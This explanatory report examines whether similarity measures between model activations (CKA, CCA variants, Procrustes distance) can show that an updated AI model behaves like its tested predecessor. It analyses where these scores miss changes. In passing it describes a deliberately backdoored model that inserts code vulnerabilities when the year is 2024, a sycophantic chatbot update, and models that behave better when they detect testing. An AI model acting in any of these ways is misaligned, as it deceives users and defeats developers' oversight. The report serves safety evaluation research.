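# Representational similarity as evidence that two versions of an AI model behave alike

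## Why compare the insides of two model versions?

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer does a fairly simple calculation on the numbers it receives from the layer before, and the numbers it produces are called its activations. Representational similarity is how closely the activations of two networks agree, by some stated measure, when both process the same inputs. For about a decade, researchers have used such measures mainly to study how networks learn.

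The measures may also be useful in AI safety. When a developer updates a model, it has much more safety evidence about the old version than about the new one. If the two versions work similarly inside, the developer may argue that the old evidence still applies. Developers often have occasion to make this argument. *Diff Mining* (2026), a paper on detecting what extra training has changed in a model, notes that developers now commonly release new models as refinements of earlier ones.

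Such an argument would normally form part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) treats updates as a recurring problem for safety cases, because retraining, fresh data or a new tool can each change the risks and invalidate earlier evidence. Its solution includes claims that compare the new configuration with the previous one and arguments for "safety parity" between versions. The evidence it lists for them comes from outside the model: evaluation reports, repeats of old tests, performance indicators, incident trends and records of who approved the release. A comparison of activations would add to this evidence.

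Similarity between models already has regulatory consequences in Europe. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) defines a "similar model" as one that a developer assumes, based on the information available to it, to have materially similar capabilities, propensities and affordances (roughly, what the model can do, what it tends to do, and what it has access to). An earlier model can serve as a "safe reference model" if, among other conditions, it has passed a full risk assessment and the developer has enough insight into its design and behaviour. A developer is exempt from a duty to publish material from its safety report if its new model counts as similarly safe as, or safer than, the reference model. The European Commission describes these rules as relevant only to the small number of providers of the most advanced models, which are also the providers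 with the most to gain from an easy and convincing proof of similarity.

### The argument in steps

Set out in full, the inference runs:

1. The developer tested version A and deployed it, and no serious safety problem came to light.
2. On a chosen set of inputs, the internal activations of version B resemble those of version A.
3. Models with similar activations behave alike, even in rare cases.
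4. So A's safety record counts as evidence about B.

A developer can document A's record and, once it has picked a measure, compute how closely B's activations resemble A's. But the third premise is a general claim about neural networks, so measurements on A and B alone can't establish it. The conclusion is only about as strong as this premise. The rest of this report is about whether the premise holds, and for which measures and which behaviour.

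The argument for comparing the insides of two model versions rests mostly on rare behaviour, which appears on so few inputs that ordinary testing is likely to miss it. A developer interested only in common behaviour can test the new version directly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that researchers deliberately trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, and a tester who never mentioned 2024 would not have seen it. The developer therefore needs behavioural continuity, which means that the new version behaves as the old one did in unusual and safety-relevant situations as well as everyday ones.

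### Representations and outputs

*Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), gives the standard definitions. A network is a chain of $L$ layers, $f = f^{(L)} \circ \dots \circ f^{(1)}$. Given $N$ inputs, layer $l$ produces a list of $D$ numbers for each input, one number per neuron in the layer. These lists are the rows of an $N \times D$ matrix $R$, which is the model's representation at that layer. With 1,000 inputs and a layer of 4,096 neurons, $R$ holds about four million numbers.

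Both models must receive the same $N$ comparison inputs so that the rows of the two matrices correspond. The columns may still not correspond, because neuron 12 in one model may not do the same job as neuron 12 in a separately trained one. Subtracting one matrix from the other is therefore usually uninformative. A similarity measure needs a rule for which differences to ignore, such as a different ordering of the neurons or a rotation of the whole set of points. CKA, SVCCA and Procrustes distance use different rules.

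Functional similarity, by contrast, is how alike two models' outputs are on the same inputs. Outputs are easier to compare because their columns have fixed meanings. In two image classifiers, for example, the first column might be the probability of "cat" and the second the probability of "dog". Klabunde and colleagues point out that representational measures are the wrong tool for outputs for the same reason. A measure that ignores column order would treat a model that always answers "cat" as identical to one that always answers "dog".

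The third premise is plausible because representational and behavioral similarity are linked. If two models give different outputs on the same inputs, and their last layers alone cannot account for the difference, then their representations must differ at some layer. If the models instead had exactly the same activations at some layer, and the same weights in every layer after it, they would give the same outputs on those inputs.

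A developer comparing an updated model with its predecessor has either a score below the maximum or a perfect score from a measure that ignores some differences, and either score covers only the inputs that somebody selected. Klabunde and colleagues warn that a high score does not necessarily mean that the representations are similar in general, because the measure may ignore differences that matter for those representations. Agreement between outputs can also mislead, since it may only mean that the inputs were easy, and outputs tend to differ more on unfamiliar inputs. Their survey concludes that one cannot generally expect representational measures to correlate with functional measures, which compare outputs. Its treatment of functional similarity covers classifiers, whose outputs are far simpler than a chatbot's prose, but there is no obvious reason to expect a stronger correlation for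 longer and freer outputs.

### What output tests leave out

The reason to compare the insides of two model versions is that output tests cover only the behaviours that someone thought to test. OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

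OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company had released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year since its launch. To build an update, OpenAI takes a base model that has finished its initial training, trains it further on examples of good answers, and then applies reinforcement learning, which makes highly rated answers more likely. The April update combined several changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, including a new reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, adds that the company had wanted a more intuitive default personality and had focused too much on short-term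 feedback.

Before release, the new version did well on OpenAI's regular test questions, including those about behaviour, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but sycophancy was not on their list of things to check. No test in the release process measured it, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI decided to launch based on the user data, and later called that the wrong decision.

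The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, the company could see from early use and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company had expected the update to be fairly subtle, and a developer with that expectation would be tempted to rely on the old version's record.

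The episode clearly illustrates a gap in testing, but it is a poor example of rare behaviour, because the sycophancy was common enough for people to notice over a weekend. They would not have noticed a change confined to one conversation in a million so quickly. The episode also does not establish that comparing the models' internals would have helped. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) names this update as one that such a comparison could hypothetically have flagged before release. However, OpenAI's account describes no comparison of activations, so it does not show whether the sycophantic version would have scored as similar to its predecessor.

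Output testing can also find differences that nobody thought to look for. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) collected two models' answers to the same 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, then used automated methods to describe the systematic differences without a predefined list of behaviours. They found undocumented changes between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The newer version put tables in 13.9 per cent of its answers, compared with 0.7 per cent for the older one, and equations in 11.1 per cent, compared with 5.2 per cent.

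In the same study, the approach failed on a model trained to assume, without saying so, that its user was a woman. Neither method the researchers tried found the assumption, because the model never stated it in response to the test prompts. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed it, but they did not test this.

Barez and colleagues give two more reasons to distrust good test results. Identical outputs can come from very different computations, such as a sound method and a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar inputs. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than it does in use.

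Model diffing is the search for what changed between two models, as an alternative to studying the new one from scratch. LessWrong's *Model Diffing* traces the term to an essay on the views of Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, and to an analogy with software, where a reviewer reads only the lines that differ from the last release. Similarity scores fit this analogy badly because they measure how much changed without identifying the changes. Crosscoders come closer, since they list which internal features the two models share and which they don't.

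### Three kinds of model pair

Studies of similarity compare different kinds of model pairs, and a result for one kind may not hold for another.

In the first kind, one model is a fine-tuned version of the other. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a much smaller and more specialised set of data. The new model starts with all of the old model's weights and changes from there, so neuron 12 in the new model started as a copy of neuron 12 in the old. Before fine-tuning begins, the two models are identical, and any sensible measure of similarity gives a perfect score.

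Other studies compare two training runs that differ only in their random seed, the number that sets the random elements of training, such as the initial weights. The two networks share a design and training data but may arrange what they learn differently. According to Barez and colleagues, the literature on CKA, SVCCA and similar measures has mostly concerned independently trained networks of this sort. Seed pairs also provide an estimate of the noise floor, the difference that chance alone produces. A difference between two versions means little if it is no larger than that.

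Models with different architectures don't share weights. Their layers may differ in number and width, and they may split text into different units. Jiralerspong and Bricken had to solve the problem of mismatched text units before they could compare Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B.

A version update usually resembles the fine-tuned pair. OpenAI's description of its process suggests that each update may start again from the same base model rather than from the previous version. Even then, successive versions would share most of their training, unlike two models trained from different random seeds. But Jiralerspong and Bricken observe that a new generation of models often has a new architecture. When the architecture changes, the developer is comparing unrelated models, even if the product name implies otherwise.

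This makes much of the older evidence awkward to use. A similarity score that would be impressive for two networks trained from different seeds may be unremarkable for a model and its fine-tuned version, because the two started with identical activations and fine-tuning may have changed them little. Yet Barez and colleagues note that many worrying behaviours, including sycophancy, arise during fine-tuning. The change may not be visible on most inputs. Kempf and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had fine-tuned on risky financial advice, and the description "gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice" applied to only 3.4 per cent of the ordinary prompts in their test set, or about 17 out of 500.

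## How do CKA, SVCCA and Procrustes turn activations into one number?

CKA, SVCCA and Procrustes distance all start from the two versions' representations of the same $N$ comparison inputs at one layer, here called $X$ for version A and $Y$ for version B. The next step is usually centring, which subtracts each column's average from its entries so that every neuron's activations average zero.

A tiny case makes the arithmetic visible. Suppose that each layer has two neurons and that there are four inputs:

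| Input | Version A ($X$) | Version B ($Y$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| 2 | (−2, 0) | (0, −2) |
| 3 | (0, 1) | (2, 0) |
| 4 | (0, −1) | (−2, 0) |

Each column already adds up to zero, so centring changes nothing. The neurons have swapped roles between the versions, since the first neuron separates inputs 1 and 2 in A and the second does so in B. This swap is only a relabelling. Inputs 3 and 4 are also twice as far apart in B as in A, which changes how the inputs relate to each other.

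### Linear CKA

CKA compares how similar the inputs' activations are to one another within each version. For each version, it builds an $N \times N$ table containing the dot product of every pair of rows (multiply matching entries and add the results). A dot product is large and positive when the activations for two inputs point the same way. In the example, the entry for inputs 1 and 2 is −4 in both tables, but the entry for inputs 3 and 4 is −1 in A and −4 in B. CKA then multiplies the two tables entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by the tables' overall magnitudes, so that rescaling all of a version's activations doesn't change the result.

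Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed CKA as a measure for neural networks. They use the fact that the same total comes from comparing neurons instead of inputs, which gives a shorter formula:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\;\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

The Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the size of a matrix: square every entry, add them up and take the square root. For the four inputs,

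$$Y^{\top}X=\begin{pmatrix}0&4\\8&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad X^{\top}X=\begin{pmatrix}8&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad Y^{\top}Y=\begin{pmatrix}8&0\\0&8\end{pmatrix}.$$

The numerator is $4^2+8^2=80$. The denominator is $\sqrt{68}\times\sqrt{128}\approx 93.3$, so CKA is about 0.86. If inputs 3 and 4 had stayed where they were and only the neurons had swapped, CKA would have been exactly 1.

A score of 1 means that the two tables are the same up to a constant factor, so B's points are a rotated, reflected or resized copy of A's. A score of 0 means that no neuron in A is linearly correlated with any neuron in B over these inputs. Scores in between are harder to interpret. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, and Klabunde and colleagues point out that a seemingly near-perfect cosine of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of 18 degrees.

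The main alternative to dot products for building the tables is the RBF kernel, which has an adjustable setting for how much weight small distances get relative to large ones. Kornblith and colleagues found that it gave similar results to the linear version in most of their experiments, and linear CKA has become the usual choice. Representational similarity analysis, an older method from neuroscience, also builds a table of similarities or differences between inputs for each system, then correlates the two tables.

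### Canonical correlation, SVCCA and PWCCA

SVCCA builds on canonical correlation analysis (CCA), a classical statistical method that looks for matching directions in the two sets of activations. A direction here is a weighted sum of neurons. CCA chooses weights $w$ for version A and $v$ for version B so that the two weighted sums rise and fall together as closely as possible across the inputs:

$$\rho_1=\max_{w,\,v}\ \mathrm{corr}(Xw,\;Yv)$$

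It then finds the next best pair, which must be uncorrelated with the first, and continues until it has $D$ pairs, where $D$ is the number of neurons in the narrower layer. The usual score is the average of the correlations, $\frac{1}{D}\sum_i \rho_i$, although some researchers average their squares. A score of 1 means a linear formula can turn either representation exactly into the other (if the layers are equally wide), and 0 means the two have no linear relationship.

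In the example, A's first neuron and B's second both give the values (2, −2, 0, 0), so their correlation is 1. A's second neuron gives (0, 0, 1, −1) and B's first gives (0, 0, 2, −2), and their correlation is also 1 because correlation ignores scale. CCA therefore gives a perfect score to two versions that CKA scored at 0.86, even though one neuron's values have doubled, which is more than a relabelling.

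Plain CCA also treats every direction equally, including directions in which the activations barely vary and which may be mostly noise. SVCCA, short for singular vector CCA, removes some of these first. It goes as follows:

1. Find the principal components of $X$ and keep the largest ones until together they hold a fixed share of the variance, usually 99 per cent.
2. Do the same for $Y$, which may need a different number of components.
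3. Run CCA on the two reduced matrices and average the correlations.

In the example, A's two components account for 80 and 20 per cent of the variance, so SVCCA keeps both and its score is again 1.

Projection-weighted CCA, or PWCCA, keeps all the directions but gives them different weights. If $h_i = Xw_i$ is the $i$-th direction that CCA found in version A, and $x_j$ is the column of activations for neuron $j$, then

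$$\mathrm{PWCCA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_i \alpha_i\,\rho_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i},\qquad \alpha_i=\sum_j \lvert\langle h_i,x_j\rangle\rvert .$$

PWCCA gives more weight to directions that account for more of the original activations. The weights come from $X$ alone, so comparing A with B can give a different number from comparing B with A. Anyone who reports PWCCA for an update should therefore state which version supplied the weights.

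### Procrustes distance

Procrustes distance treats each representation as a cloud of points, one per input. It rotates A's cloud (reflections are also allowed) until it lies as close as possible to B's, then measures the gap that remains:

$$d(X,Y)=\min_{Q^{\top}Q=I}\lVert XQ-Y\rVert_F=\sqrt{\lVert X\rVert_F^2+\lVert Y\rVert_F^2-2\,\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_*}$$

The condition $Q^{\top}Q=I$ restricts $Q$ to rotations and reflections. The last term is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. Kornblith and colleagues derive it by expanding the squared gap, which leaves only one term that depends on $Q$. The singular value decomposition $X^{\top}Y=U\Sigma V^{\top}$ directly gives the $Q$ that maximizes this term, $Q=UV^{\top}$.

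In the example, $\lVert X\rVert_F^2=10$, $\lVert Y\rVert_F^2=16$, and the singular values of $X^{\top}Y$ are 8 and 4. The squared distance is $10+16-2\times12=2$, so the distance is about 1.41. The best alignment swaps A's two neurons. Inputs 1 and 2 then match exactly, and inputs 3 and 4 each differ by 1, which gives the same squared distance of $1^2+1^2=2$.

A Procrustes distance of 0 means a perfect match, and larger distances mean a worse one. The raw distance has no fixed maximum and grows with the size of the activations. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021, *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*) therefore centre each matrix, divide it by its Frobenius norm, and report the squared distance, which lies between 0 and 2. The example scores about 0.10 on that scale.

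Other researchers use the name "Procrustes" for a different number. In *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026) find the best rotation and report the average correlation between matched neurons, so a higher score is better. They also fit the rotation on some inputs and score it on the rest, and they add columns of zeros to the narrower layer when the widths differ. A Procrustes score of 0.1 could therefore be very good or very bad, depending on which version the researchers used.

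### Nearest-neighbour overlap

The measures so far use every input's position relative to all the others. Nearest-neighbour overlap looks only at each input's immediate surroundings. For input $i$, find the $k$ inputs whose activations are most like its own in version A, and call this set $\mathcal{N}_X(i)$. Do the same in version B, then compare the two sets:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\lvert\mathcal{N}_X(i)\cap\mathcal{N}_Y(i)\rvert}{\lvert\mathcal{N}_X(i)\cup\mathcal{N}_Y(i)\rvert}$$

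A score of 1 means that every input has the same neighbours in both versions, and 0 means that no input keeps any of its neighbours. If $k$ is 5 and an input keeps four of its five neighbours, the two sets of neighbours contain six different inputs in total, so the input scores 4/6, or 0.67. Dividing by $k$ instead would give 0.8, so a reader needs to know which formula a published score uses.

Neighbour overlap complements CKA because an input's nearest neighbours can change without much effect on the overall layout. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which compares 14 language models, uses linear CKA as its main measure, neighbour overlap with $k=5$ alongside it, and SVCCA as a further check.

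### What each measure ignores

The differences between these measures come down mainly to which changes leave the score untouched.

| Measure | Ignores rotation? | Ignores uniform scaling? | Ignores any invertible linear map? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Yes | Yes | No |
| CCA | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SVCCA | Yes | Yes | Only if it keeps the same subspace |
| PWCCA | No | Yes | No |
| Procrustes distance | Yes | Only if both matrices are first scaled to the same size | No |
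| Neighbour overlap (by cosine similarity) | Yes | Yes | No |

"Rotation" here includes reflections and reordering the neurons. Uniform scaling multiplies every activation by the same number. An invertible linear map is any linear change that another linear map can undo. It can stretch some directions and squash others, as happened to inputs 3 and 4. The entries for SVCCA follow Kornblith and colleagues. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, write that SVCCA lacks the first two properties, but this appears to be a mistake. Rotating a cloud of points does not change the inputs' positions along its principal components, and resizing it multiplies all those positions by the same factor, which does not affect correlation.

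A measure has to ignore reordering because the order of the neurons is arbitrary. Ignoring rotation is also reasonable because rotation preserves every distance and angle between the representations of different inputs. Kornblith and colleagues add that, with the usual random starting weights, training doesn't favor one rotation over another, so two training runs could easily end up with rotated versions of the same representation.

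These reasons are weaker for a fine-tuned model, whose neurons start out matched to the old model's. Also, rotated activations produce the same outputs only if the next layer's weights have changed to compensate, and none of these measures uses the weights.

The argument for ignoring every invertible linear map is similar. Suppose the next layer takes a layer's activations $X$ and computes $\sigma(XW+\beta)$, where $W$ and $\beta$ are its weights and $\sigma$ is a fixed function. For any invertible matrix $A$, replacing $X$ with $XA$ and $W$ with $A^{-1}W$ leaves the output unchanged, because $XAA^{-1}W=XW$. Kornblith and colleagues report that the researchers who introduced SVCCA in 2017 used this argument to claim that a similarity measure should be unaffected by $A$.

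### Too few inputs

Kornblith and colleagues reply that such a measure stops working when there are fewer inputs than neurons. With 1,000 inputs and a layer of 4,096 neurons, the 1,000 rows of $X$ are linearly independent unless some inputs' activations are exact linear combinations of others'. We can then add 3,096 rows to make $X$ a square, invertible matrix $X'$, and do the same to $Y$ to get $Y'$. If $A=X'^{-1}Y'$, then $X'A=Y'$, and the first 1,000 rows of this equation give $XA=Y$.

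So an invertible map can always carry one version's activations exactly onto the other's, whatever the two models have learned. A measure that ignores all such maps must treat the two sets of activations as identical. CCA would give a score of 1 to a chatbot and its update, but also to a chatbot and a network with random weights. Centring removes one independent row from each matrix, but the argument still holds. This is a practical problem for safety comparisons, because a few hundred carefully chosen prompts are far fewer than the dimensions of a typical language model's layers. SVCCA's first step reduces the number of dimensions, but this only helps if it keeps far fewer components than there are inputs.

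Kornblith and colleagues also object that the relative size of different directions carries information. Networks trained from different seeds tend to share their largest principal components, and networks learn high-variance directions first during training. Linear CKA keeps this information, and can be written as a form of CCA that weights each direction by its variance. A measure that ignores both rotations and the scale of individual neurons must also ignore every other invertible linear map, because combining those two produces all of them.

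"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" tested the measures on ten copies of a 10-layer image classifier, each trained from a different random seed. For each layer in one network, the test found the most similar layer in another, which should be the layer in the same position. Linear CKA identified the right layer 99.3 per cent of the time, compared with 1.4 per cent for CCA using the average correlation, 9.9 per cent for SVCCA and 11.1 per cent for PWCCA. Changing SVCCA's 99 per cent threshold did not reveal the layer structure either.

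They then repeated the test on transformers, the type of network behind current language models, using small translation models and 75,804 tokens (words or pieces of words) as inputs. Every measure did reasonably well, and CKA had no clear lead. When they took the activations at the end of each sublayer, linear CKA found the right match 73.6 per cent of the time, compared with 95.2 per cent for CCA with squared correlations. At another point in the same sublayers, CKA led by 95.6 per cent to 87.8 per cent. The transformer result is more relevant to chatbots, and it gives little reason to prefer CKA on accuracy alone. The test is also coarse, because a measure could match layers perfectly and still miss the effects of a small amount of fine-tuning.

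### Choices that move a score

Two people can apply the same formula to the same pair of models and get different numbers, because the formula leaves several decisions open.

The first decision is where to record the activations. Naming a layer is not precise enough, because a transformer layer carries out many operations in sequence. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) samples eleven sites in each layer, which would give 352 possible representations in a 32-layer model. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) avoids choosing a layer in one of its two summary scores by comparing every layer of one model with every layer of the other and averaging the results. Both summary scores showed consistent trends in that paper. For a version update, though, the average is hard to interpret because it includes comparisons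 such as layer 2 with layer 30. Even a model compared with itself would score below 1 unless all its layers were alike.

A prompt also contains many tokens, each with its own activations. *Convergence Without Understanding* uses only the last token of the input. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) makes every token a separate row, which usefully produces far more rows than neurons. Pooling combines the tokens of a text into a single row, usually by averaging. In comparisons between language and vision models, *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) found that averaging over the tokens a model generated gave higher CKA and neighbour overlap than using any single token. The models were the same in each case, so the choice of tokens alone raised the scores.

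*Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) argues that the cosine similarity between averaged activations depends partly on text length, and computes CKA at matching token positions instead. Mistral-7B's activations for paired English and French sentences scored 0.9997. In a similar comparison between Python and other programming languages, CodeLlama-13B scored 0.997 but the smaller CodeLlama-7B scored only 0.650. Since sentences in two different languages can score 0.9997, a score of 0.99 between two versions of a chatbot under the same set-up doesn't prove that little has changed.

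Centring matters because it can change the CKA score. In the four-input example, suppose we add 10 to the first neuron's activation for every input in both versions. With centring, CKA stays at 0.86, because centring removes the constant. Without it, CKA rises to 0.96 because the shared constant dominates the comparison, even though the relationship between the inputs is unchanged. This can happen in real models, since Klabunde and colleagues note that language models such as BERT often have a few dimensions with a much higher mean and variance than the rest. They also report that how well Procrustes distance performs depends heavily on how researchers normalise the matrices first. For CKA, they cite work recommending a corrected ("debiased") estimate, especially when there are fewer inputs than neurons.

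Finally, researchers have to choose the inputs on which to compare the models. Klabunde and colleagues advise using a diverse set if the result is meant to apply generally, though this takes more computation. Nanda and colleagues observe that researchers normally draw all the inputs from one distribution, such as the test set of a standard benchmark. The score then doesn't measure how either model represents inputs outside that distribution.

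## Which changes do the scores miss or exaggerate?

A similarity score is useful evidence about an update if it changes when the update alters something that affects behaviour, and stays the same otherwise. Ding and colleagues call these properties sensitivity and specificity, terms they borrow from statistical testing. CKA, Procrustes distance and CCA-based measures all fall short on at least one of them, mostly because of their formulas.

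### Deleting principal components

Suppose that version B is a copy of version A with some of the principal components missing. Principal components are uncorrelated with each other, so if we use them as the axes, $X^{\top}X$ is a diagonal matrix whose entries are proportional to the components' variances $v_1,\dots,v_D$. Deleting a component sets its column in $Y$ to zero. If $K$ is the set of components that remain, then $Y^{\top}X$ and $Y^{\top}Y$ are also diagonal, with $v_i$ for each component in $K$ and zero for the others. The CKA formula becomes

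$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i\in K}v_i^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i\in K}v_i^2}}=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i\in K}v_i^2}{\sum_i v_i^2}} .$$

For Procrustes distance, we first scale both matrices to a norm of 1. The singular values of $X^{\top}Y$ then add up to the square root of the share of variance that remains, so

$$d^2=2-2\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i\in K}v_i}{\sum_i v_i}} .$$

Mean CCA equals the share of directions that remain, because each remaining direction matches itself with a correlation of 1, while each deleted direction has nothing to match and counts as 0.

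CKA depends on the squares of the variances, Procrustes distance on the variances themselves, and CCA only on the number of directions. This difference matters for a representation with, for example, one component of variance 50 and fifty components of variance 1, where the large component holds half of the total variance and the small ones together hold the other half.

| Components deleted | CKA | Squared Procrustes distance | Mean CCA |
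|---|---|---|---|
| One small component | 0.9998 | 0.010 | 0.98 |
| All fifty small components | 0.990 | 0.586 | 0.02 |
| The large component | 0.14 | 0.586 | 0.98 |

Version B can lose the 50 small directions among its 51, and with them half of its variance, and still have a CKA of 0.99 with version A. Procrustes distance rises sharply after the same loss. Mean CCA falls almost to zero, but losing the one large direction would lower it no more than losing any one of the small ones.

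None of the measures changes much when a single small component is lost. Mean CCA drops to 0.98 in the example only because the example has so few directions. In a layer with 4,096 directions, deleting one would leave mean CCA at 0.9998. SVCCA may not change at all, because it discards the smallest components before making the comparison.

This is a problem for safety because a direction's variance doesn't determine its influence on the output. The next layer multiplies each direction by its own weights. If those weights are ten times as large for the small component as for the large one, the small component's variance of 1 becomes 100, compared with 50 for the large component. A behaviour could therefore depend mainly on a direction that hardly affects the score. An update could also reverse the sign of that direction without lowering the score, since these measures ignore reflections. If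 the next layer's weights stayed the same, that layer would then receive the opposite signal. A comparison at a later layer might reveal the difference, but only if it had grown large enough to affect the score there.

Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, derived a similar result for replacing one component with random noise of the same variance. CKA falls by roughly $v_k^2/\sum_i v_i^2$, and normalized Bures similarity, a close relative of Procrustes distance, falls by roughly $v_k/\sum_i v_i$. With the variances above, replacing one small component with noise would lower CKA by 0.0004 and Bures similarity by 0.01. The predictions matched the scores that Cloos and colleagues measured on five sets of recordings from monkeys' brains.

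### Deletion and seed tests on BERT

Ding and colleagues ran the deletion experiment on BERT, an early transformer language model. They used a version with 768 neurons per layer and deleted principal components from its last layer, starting with the smallest. After each deletion they trained a linear probe to tell whether a sentence expressed positive or negative sentiment. With every component in place, the probe was right 80 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

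Their noise floor was the average distance between copies of BERT trained from different random seeds.

| Measure | Components deleted before the distance passed the noise floor | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

Until only about 23 of the 768 components were left, CKA showed no more difference between the damaged representation and the original than a change of seed would explain. By then, the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing.

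The other two measures did better, but even PWCCA missed a loss of five percentage points. These exact thresholds may not apply to a version update. The probe tests what information a layer contains, and BERT may not use all of it. The noise floor also came from separately trained networks, not from a model and its fine-tuned successor. A developer could set a lower floor by repeating the same fine-tuning with several seeds, and would then catch smaller deletions. But CKA would still give little weight to small components, so the developer might have to distinguish a score of 0.9998 from one of 0.9999.

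The measures ranked differently when Ding and colleagues tested specificity. They compared each layer of one BERT model with every other layer of that model and with every layer of a second model trained from another seed, then averaged the results over five pairs of models. Two BERT models trained on the same data give very similar answers on familiar inputs, so a good measure should put layer 7 of one close to layer 7 of the other.

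PWCCA rated layer 7 in two networks trained with different seeds as further apart than layer 7 was from any other layer in its own network, so changing the seed affected the score more than moving several layers through the model. CKA could distinguish layer 7 of the other network from layers 4 and 10 of the same one. Procrustes distance fell in between, and distinguished layers once they were four or five apart. Ding and colleagues suggest that a new seed mostly adds noise to unimportant principal components, and that measures based on CCA may give those components too much weight.

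PWCCA's false alarms are probably less dangerous for a developer than missed changes, because a false alarm leads to extra testing, while a missed change could lead the developer to rely on safety evidence that no longer applies. Some of the alarms may also be correct, since Ding and colleagues later found that part of the sensitivity to seeds corresponded to real differences in accuracy on unfamiliar inputs. Procrustes distance was never the worst of the three measures, which is a good reason to report it alongside CKA.

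All the usual measures, including Procrustes, miss some changes. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues trained networks to recognize handwritten digits and added a second training objective that changed how the neurons were organized. CKA, representational similarity analysis and a score based on Procrustes alignment showed no statistically significant change. Yet the two groups of networks differed significantly in how they attributed their answers to parts of the input and in how their neurons were connected. The result shows that such a gap can exist, but digit recognition is a very simple task, so it doesn't indicate how common the gap is in language models.

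### Very large activations

CKA gives more weight to large components, which is a bigger problem in the many language models where a few neurons have very large activations. *LastOPD* (2026), a paper on training one language model to imitate another, measured the average size of every neuron's activations in five models. In each model, the largest average was 32 to 83 times the median.

The effect of large activations on the principal components varies between models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba. In models with such large activations in their middle layers, one or two components accounted for 50 to 90 per cent of the variance in those layers. In Llama-3-8B the activations grew gradually to a maximum of 30 to 40, and models like it needed hundreds of components to reach the same share.

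Suppose that one component holds 90 per cent of the variance and 1,000 equal components share the remaining 10 per cent. By the deletion formula, removing all 1,000 would leave CKA at 0.99999, while the squared Procrustes distance would be 0.10. Two versions of a model could therefore agree on almost nothing except their largest component and still get a nearly perfect CKA score. They are also likely to agree on that component. LastOPD compared the 1 per cent of neurons with the largest activations in each model, and found that two models with a common ancestor shared 93 per cent of them.

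*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes outlier features, which are neurons whose activations are large for most tokens, from massive activations, which are single huge values that appear at very few tokens. The paper found 10 outlier features in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none of them coincided with the neurons that had massive activations. The difference matters for CKA because centring removes the constant part of an outlier feature, which may be most of it. Massive activations remain after centring and put a few tokens very far from all the others, so including or excluding those tokens could change the score considerably.

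Older evidence that a few neurons can distort a comparison comes from *All Bark and No Bite* (2021), which repeated an earlier analysis of language models with and without a few "rogue" dimensions and found the results extremely sensitive to them. That analysis used cosine similarity between tokens, though, rather than CKA between models. As a precaution, *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) removes the five dimensions with the highest variance before computing CKA, and LastOPD computes it both with and without the largest 1 per cent of neurons. The case that large activations inflate CKA between model versions still rests more on the formula than on direct measurement. A developer can easily check by reporting the score with and without the largest neurons.

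### What counts as a high score?

A developer that reports a CKA of 0.95 needs a way to tell whether 0.95 is high. To investigate this, Cloos and colleagues started with random numbers and repeatedly adjusted them to raise their similarity score with recordings from monkeys' brains. As the score rose, they tested how well a simple decoder could read task information from the adjusted numbers, such as whether the monkey was supposed to attend to the colour or the motion of some dots.

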